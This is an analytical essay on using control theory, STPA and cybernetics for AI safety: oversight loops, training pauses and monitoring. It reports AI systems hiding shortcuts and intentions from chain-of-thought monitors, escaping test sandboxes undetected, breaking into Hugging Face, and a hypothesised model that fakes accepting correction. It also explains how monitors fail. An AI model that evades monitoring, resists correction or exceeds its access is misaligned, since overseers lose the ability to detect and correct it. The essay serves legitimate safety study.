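The sensors have to cover every way in which the system might drift. Suppose a system's deviation from its target has one part that the tests measure and another that they miss. Both parts grow by a fifth with each new version, and retraining then halves the measured part. If the measured part starts at 1, it is almost zero after 20 versions. If the missed part starts at 0.1, it grows to 3.8. The test results improve with every version, but the system ends up further from its target than it started.

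### What the critics say

One commenter on Millidge's article objects that we have only a vague idea of the set point and can't reliably measure how far a model is from it. If we could, the commenter argues, we could change the weights to reduce that distance directly, and "we wouldn't need any of the technology of control theory".

The objection about measurement is right and is the most serious problem for Millidge's plan, but the conclusion about control theory goes too far. Changing the weights step by step to reduce a measured error is already a form of feedback, and a system that keeps improving itself would need to be measured and corrected again after each change. Developers would still have to decide how strongly and how often to correct it, though none of that helps if the measure is wrong.

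A vague set point may be less of an obstacle. Developers don't need to specify perfect values to say that a system must not disable its monitoring or lie to its testers. A controller could try to keep the system inside a region that excludes such behaviour, as a safety filter does, instead of holding it at one ideal point. The region is easier to define, but developers would still need to detect the behaviour.

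Another commenter points out that rocket engineers know how a rocket moves, but nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement. Millidge answers that a controller can work with a rough model, as the heated room's controller did with a gain of 0.4. But somebody has to know the direction of the effect, as the reversed reward shows. Even then, the loop can become unstable if the gain is too high or, as in Doyle's example, if the model is slightly wrong.

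Self-improvement may also happen in jumps. A commenter argues that a small change to an AI system can have large effects, and that passing some threshold of ability could make earlier trends misleading. This would undermine derivative control, which relies on the recent trend continuing, and Millidge's claim that a system kept near its target stays easy to control. Stein's warning about weak actuators also applies, because a single jump could move the system too far from its target for the controller to bring it back. Smaller rounds of improvement with a test after each would reduce this risk, but only if the developers can choose the size of each round.

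The hardest objection concerns a plant that resists. According to one commenter, Millidge has misunderstood the pessimists. They don't mainly fear that a small initial error will grow. They think that the first system will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only because it is too weak to do otherwise. Once it becomes more capable, it will realise that being corrected would get in the way of its goals, and will try to prevent it. A rocket never tries to deceive its navigators. (The commenter does not share this pessimism, and thinks that future systems will probably care about what they say they care about.)

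Millidge's plan deals with this by starting with a system that accepts correction and trying to keep it that way. A mostly aligned system would try to stay aligned, so it would help the controller or at least not fight it. This is plausible if the system does accept correction at the start, but the plan then relies on that assumption for much of the control that feedback was supposed to provide. The sensors would also have to distinguish a system that accepts correction from one that only appears to while it waits for a chance to resist.

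The same commenter suspects that more than 80 percent of what Millidge calls feedback control is two familiar ideas, human oversight and using AI systems to help align their successors. That seems roughly right. The vocabulary of control theory still helps us ask whether an oversight plan has an adequate sensor, a working actuator and a short enough delay.

### When closing the loop is the danger

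*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author wants a moratorium on AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems without a person in the loop, and guesses that this would make us perhaps 20 percent safer. The author draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where a system that automatically launches missiles after an attack is more dangerous than one that leaves the final decision to a person.

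One of the article's commenters, who is optimistic about such systems, gives a good example of what could go wrong. A chatbot checks its own answers by research, stores the results, and uses them to filter the text for its next round of training. If it once accepts a false claim as fact, it will remove the texts that contradict that claim. Later versions can't learn the truth because they never see it, so the feedback loop steers them towards the mistake.

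Much of the conflict with Millidge disappears if we distinguish two kinds of loop. In an *improvement loop*, a system measures its own performance and changes itself to do better. In a *correction loop*, somebody checks whether the system's behaviour is acceptable and changes it if not. The moratorium targets improvement loops that run without people. Millidge expects improvement loops to exist, since so much money is going into AI, and wants a correction loop around them. Millidge and the moratorium's proponents would both like people to inspect the system between rounds of improvement.

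They differ on whether the correction loop can be automatic. If an AI system does the measuring and correcting, the loop can keep up with rapid improvement, but an error in its judgement may pass into every later version. Keeping people in the loop makes such errors easier to notice but slows the whole process. A commenter calls the moratorium a "non-starter" because its safety comes from making AI less capable, and the author replies that this is the intention.

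The companies are not moving towards a moratorium. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, together with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". How much those people could do would depend on how much of the process they could observe.

### A sensor that training can spoil

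One of the most useful sensors at present is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, often called a *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning can be informative because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and does not score the reasoning directly. The reasoning can then contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A second AI system can read the reasoning and raise an alarm.

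This works only while developers do not use the sensor's readings as a training target. Suppose they penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The model could avoid the penalty by working honestly, but it could also take the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

In either case, the penalty would seem to work very well to anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts. In control terms, it would act partly on the sensor instead of the system the sensor measures. It would also fail Millidge's test for an actuator, since increasing it might not push the model towards honest work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's Jakub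 Pachocki said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions by lying in their reasoning.

A controller uses its sensor's readings to decide on corrections. If the correction is more training, the model may learn to change the reading without fixing the problem the sensor is meant to detect. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some sensors out of training and using them only to decide whether to stop. Some risk remains, because developers who stop a run, change something and try again until there is no alarm are also selecting for models that don't set it off.

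Written reasoning is becoming less informative for other reasons too. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, which is close to what control engineers mean by observability. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing methods of oversight largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

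According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check calculations the model doesn't write down.

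AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI instructed the models to do this, the test measures their ability to hide things, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions therefore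 still works in some conditions but is not a reliable replacement for readable reasoning.

Sensors for alignment also cost money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is cheap if the monitoring works, but anyone who argues that feedback is efficient has to include this cost.

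### Seconds to stop, an hour to decide

OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing figures for how quickly it could act on an alarm. It introduced new procedures in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under these, according to Fortune, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

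OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, added a faster actuator. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet.

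If the August time limits still apply, an hour could pass between an ambiguous alarm and an order that takes 35 seconds to carry out. Nearly all of that time would go to detecting the problem and deciding what it means, so a faster switch would hardly help. The automatic stop avoids this delay, but only because a program can check whether the model has reached the internet. Judging whether the model is pursuing the wrong goal still requires a person, or another model whose judgement people trust.

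A pause, like any off switch, works whatever has gone wrong, as long as stopping is safe. Stopping a training run is usually safe, and the main drawback is lost time.

OpenAI has paused training more than once. In the summer, it halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks to allow time to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its training for safety reasons and resume it. They also show the feedback loop responding after something had gone wrong. Feedback normally works this way, which is acceptable only if the first error is survivable.

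Millidge's plan would test the system after every round, whether or not an alarm had gone off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves in that direction by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company eventually aims for a full *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that achieving the same rigor for AI will be difficult.

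A pause freezes the system but doesn't move it back towards its target. Developers have to find and correct the fault before they resume, and they will rely on many of the same sensors they used before the pause. If the model has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning, rereading that reasoning during the pause may not reveal them.

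## What would a revival of cybernetics add to AI safety, and what speaks against it?

The feedback loop that stops a training run at OpenAI includes people as well as software, but the equations used to control heaters and aircraft leave people out. Advocates of reviving cybernetics disagree about what that would involve. Some want AI researchers to adopt formal control theory. Others want them to borrow a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control, or to build a discipline that studies people, machines and their surroundings together.

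### Ten layers and a toy model

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. In Perrier's view, much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and researchers have no shared way to work out how one safety measure affects another. Perrier therefore divides an AI system into ten layers and describes what people can measure and adjust at each.

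| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Lowering a chip's voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Confining a program to a sandbox |
| 3. AI framework | Capping the size of gradients during training |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing unimportant weights |
| 5. Training | Choosing the training data |
| 6. Behaviour | Setting a minimum score on a task |
| 7. Internal workings | Changing activations |
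| 8. Preferences and safety | Designing the reward |
| 9. Several AI systems together | Setting rules for how they communicate |
| 10. Society | Regulation |

The layers affect each other. For example, poor training data can cause a good filter on the model's output to fail. Perrier wants each layer's controller to guarantee something specific, such as a range its outputs stay within, so that engineers can rely on that guarantee when they design the layer above.

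A toy model shows how this might work for training and behaviour. Let w be the list of a model's weights, u the change that training makes to them, and y a safety score:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

The list c gives each weight's contribution to the score y. The controller is designed to hold y at a target, such as a toxicity limit, while keeping the weights and the updates small. With linear equations, quadratic penalties and Gaussian noise, the best controller is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the score and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) to calculate the update.

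The toy model treats the weights as hidden and c as known, but developers can read every weight and don't know how the weights determine a safety score.

The value of c also changes as the weights change. Even the simplest two-layer network multiplies its weights together, so its score might be w₁ × w₂. Raising w₁ then raises the score when w₂ is 1, but lowers it if training has moved w₂ to −1. A controller that still relied on the old c would push the score the wrong way, much as GPT-2's training did when a bug reversed the reward.

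A single score also isn't enough to determine billions of weights. If y is the sum of two weights, it stays the same when one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. If noise affects the two weights independently, the difference between them keeps drifting without any effect on y. The filter's uncertainty about that difference then grows at every step, so the steady filter that Perrier's equations require would not exist. The equation for y also has no term for a prompt, so one number has to represent the model's behaviour towards every user. And while a toxicity limit is easy to write down, nobody has a comparable set point for values in general.

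Perrier calls the example a toy and doesn't want to abandon experiments. In response to worries about complexity, Perrier argues that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. This is true when engineers can say how wrong their model might be, but they can't yet do that for the link between weights and behaviour. Doyle showed that LQG control can become unstable when the model is off by a tenth of a percent. The ten layers are more useful as a checklist than as a source of guarantees. A developer who claims that a filter makes a model safe can use them to check what the claim assumes about the training data, the sandbox and the people in charge.

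### Accidents without a broken part

The software on the Mars Polar Lander shut down its descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the landing, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*, no component failed. In a less serious case, a rental company fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars while they were on a ferry, and they blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

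Leveson's accident model, STAMP (*System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes*), treats such accidents as failures of control. Safety depends on controllers that keep a system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Each acts on a *process model*, which represents the state of whatever it controls. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), accidents often happen when this model is wrong, as when the lander's software registered a landing in mid-air.

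STPA (*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*) is the method for finding such problems in advance. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with each controller's commands and the feedback it receives.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command, or its absence, would be unsafe.
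4. Work out how each of these unsafe situations could come about.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that deletes old data, and an engineer must approve each deletion. The company wants to prevent the permanent loss of customer records, and the hazard is that the agent deletes data the company still needs and hasn't copied. In the control structure, the engineer controls the agent and the agent controls the database. The engineer can approve a request or stop a deletion, and the engineer's only feedback is the agent's written explanation. Thomas's four types of unsafe command apply here as follows.

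| Type of unsafe command | In this example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The engineer does not stop a deletion that has gone beyond the request |
| Given when unsafe | The engineer approves the deletion of records still in use |
| Too early or too late | The engineer orders a stop after the deletion has finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | An approval for one deletion stays valid all day and covers others |

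The last step is to ask why a careful engineer would approve the wrong deletion. The agent might have written that nobody had used the records since March, and the engineer might have had no other source. Or the explanation might have been true when the agent wrote it, but another team started using the records an hour later. The engineer might also have approved 200 harmless requests that day and stopped reading them closely.

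These scenarios suggest changes to the design. The request could include the database's own record of recent use, and approval could expire after ten minutes. The database could also keep deleted records for 30 days, so that a mistaken approval would not cause a permanent loss. None of the scenarios requires a malicious agent or a lazy engineer, and testing the model alone would probably miss all of them.

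Software can enforce some of the resulting rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of STPA to an agent that reschedules meetings. The agent might move a meeting because of a medical appointment and then name the appointment in an email to colleagues. The paper's rule bars emails containing data the recipient should not see, and a separate program would check each email before the agent could send it. A formal analysis of every sequence of steps up to a fixed length quickly found leaks without such rules and none with them. The user would confirm only doubtful cases, because people stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many. The result covers a simplified model of the agent and depends on correct labels for private data.

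### What STPA found at an imaginary AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical frontier AI company. It bases the company's safeguards on what real developers have published.

STPA drew attention to delay. A safety team can recognise the danger and give the right order to shut down an agent, but still be too late because the decision went through a slow procedure or the alarm sat in a queue. The time limits OpenAI later set for raising and assessing an alarm are the sort of information this analysis needs.

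A second method checks whether a plan for controlling something is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team in the published frameworks responsible for four tasks, including incident reporting and the decision to pause or restrict a model. They found a named authority for expanding a model's use, but none for reducing it. The companies may have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

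The third method is to look for ways ordinary work could weaken good controls. Reviewers may read the agent's explanation alongside its code and merely confirm the explanation. A new model may arrive while the monitors are still set up for the old one. Managers under pressure may grant more exceptions, drop alarms that have never caught anything and give reviewers more code to check, which weakens several safeguards at once. Over time, reviewers may also come to judge the agent's work by the standard of its earlier code and tests.

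Nobody has confirmed that these candidate problems occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they didn't rank the problems by likelihood or severity, and they note that other analysts might have produced a different list. They also used language models to suggest scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards in the tool itself, such as unlogged calls to the model and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

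STPA doesn't tell developers how to give a model good aims. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) says that its framework does not address alignment, and that the framework's use for artificial general intelligence is an open question. An agent that deliberately wrote misleading explanations would make the engineer's job much harder than the example suggests. But STPA is the most practical of the proposals for a revival, because developers can use it now and don't need an equation for the model's behaviour.

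### People, machines and their surroundings

The School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University has broader aims. In *The new cybernetics*, it describes technical systems as inseparable from the people who build them and the environments they change. It studies *cyber-physical systems*, such as drones and autonomous vehicles, which sense their surroundings and act on them. Few designers of AI systems plan even a decade ahead, but one of the school's historical examples is the stone fish traps at Brewarrina in Australia, which people used continuously for centuries, until the 1930s.

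*It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how to steer something "that reacts to being steered". Its author, Luke Hogg, concludes that regulators are part of the systems they regulate, according to the foundation's follow-up, *What Isn't Cybernetics?* (2026). For example, a rule that AI models must pass a certain test changes what developers train their models to do. A regulator who accepted Hogg's point would watch for such changes and revise the test.

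The practical recommendations are otherwise thin. The Australian school calls for interdisciplinary research and new kinds of leadership, critical thinking and training. In *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, Emerson draws on early cybernetics to imagine small, local AI systems that use limited resources, and concedes that they will probably never be profitable. These recommendations would give an engineer little help in choosing between two designs for an approval system. Carlucci and colleagues' work on reviewers and exceptions takes the same view of people and machines, but it ends with things a company could measure, such as the number and age of its exceptions.

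### The argument from scale

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which then lose to general methods that use more computation. Search and learning beat hand-written strategy in chess and Go, and general methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. If Sutton is right, such methods may also outperform carefully designed controllers.

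Results since 2019 mostly support him. Language models trained with one general method now translate, write programs and do mathematics, tasks for which researchers once built separate systems. A trained policy beat two designed controllers in the drone races, and makers of walking robots have moved towards training. In AxBench, prompting worked better with a larger model, but simple steering did not.

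However, Sutton's argument is about how well a system performs. More computation made the racing drone faster, but it didn't produce a proof that the drone would stay inside a boundary. The safety filter on the track provides such a proof but makes the machine slower. Control methods can also use more computation. Model predictive control is a form of search, and planners like V-JEPA 2 learn their models from data.

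The rules around a model can also stay in place when the model is replaced. A database that keeps deleted records for 30 days protects them from next year's agent as well as this year's, as long as the agent can't change the database's settings. But a monitor tuned to the old model will need retuning.

A harder problem is that competition may push companies to remove safety layers because they add costs. OpenAI's decision to pay for its new monitoring shows that a leading company will sometimes accept such costs, but it made that decision after its agents had broken into another company.

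### Tasks without a compact model

The equation for the heated room uses one number, 0.9, to describe how the room loses warmth. Nobody can write a similar equation for an assistant that may have to draft a contract, debug a program and comfort someone who is grieving. Doshi and colleagues limited their work to single-task agents because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements.

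One reply is that engineers can model the agent's means of acting instead of its tasks. The scheduling agent can write an enormous number of emails, but it can send them only through one tool, and a program can check the recipient and the labels on the data each time. This works well for a few narrow tools but much less well for an agent with a command line, because a command line can do almost anything a computer can.

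In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering reads the history of cybernetics as being about getting along with systems that nobody can fully know. Ashby's homeostat adapted to a glass fibre that nobody had planned for, but only after its magnets had gone outside their limits. This kind of trial and error is reasonable for tuning an email assistant's tone, but it is far too dangerous for learning which commands shut down a power station, because the system would have to shut the station down to find out.

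### Is anything left to revive?

Much of the old programme is still in use. Engineers use Kalman filters and PID controllers, and reinforcement learning relies on feedback. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's May essay, cybernetics receded as a field while its ideas passed into economics, computer science, ecology and management. Even Leveson and Thomas, whose method is closer to the old programme than most, recommend Ashby's textbook only "perhaps for historical interest". On this view, anyone who wants to use feedback should study control engineering and drop the name "cybernetics".

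But AI researchers haven't always known the ideas from control theory that they needed. Stooke and colleagues, working on training, and Nguyen and colleagues, working on steering, each showed that popular AI methods were simple controllers with well-known weaknesses, and both teams took their remedies from standard control theory. More contact between the fields would clearly help, but a good course in control engineering might provide it without a revival of cybernetics.

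Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, said in a remark quoted by the ANU School of Cybernetics that the computer science side of cybernetics had flourished while people neglected its systems theory, choosing "marketable gadgets" over a deeper understanding of the world. The published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied fit this description. They give some detail on monitoring and access controls, but much less on who keeps the rules up to date. But STPA already deals with the neglected side, so Bateson's point is a better argument for using STPA than for founding another discipline.

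### People as components

Some critics oppose a revival of cybernetics. The German theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff argues that cybernetic thinking turns political problems into problems of adaptation (*Interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff*, Institute of Network Cultures, 2026). Her example is "nudging", which became popular with governments after the 2008 financial crisis and adjusts people's behaviour without addressing the causes of the crisis. She also argues that responding to another person can never be reduced to feedback. In *Menschen spüren, dass sie immer weniger entscheiden können* (Jacobsen, 2026), an interview for the weekly Die Zeit, she describes the reduction of people to a "data body". Wiener himself feared that governments could use such technology to build a totalitarian state.

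The objection applies to the deletion example. In the diagram, the engineer is a box that receives requests and sends approvals. An engineer who refused to approve anything because the project was wrong would look like a faulty component. The analysis would work equally well for a company that used its agent to delete evidence of a crime, with "regulators recover the files" as the loss to prevent.

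Defenders can reply that including people in the diagram often protects them from blame. Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to fix the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals. Similarly, if an approver misses one dangerous request among 200, the remedy should be to fix the approval system rather than blame the approver.

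Cybernetics can also allow for control without command from above. Emerson cites Pickering's view that British cyberneticians such as Ashby and Stafford Beer used "control" to mean something closer to mutual adaptation. Nosthoff herself sees potential in Beer's work on Cybersyn, a project in Chile in the early 1970s, because Beer mostly kept the project's political purpose in view.

This reply answers the charge that feedback thinking must lead to treating people badly, but it leaves open who decides what the system is for. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses as outcomes that the developer's stakeholders find unacceptable, and they placed wider society outside the system's boundary to keep the analysis manageable. Doshi and colleagues started from the values of everyone the agent affects, including people who only attend the meetings it moves. The developer's engineers, or the people living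 next to its data centre, might list different losses, and STPA would work just as well with those.
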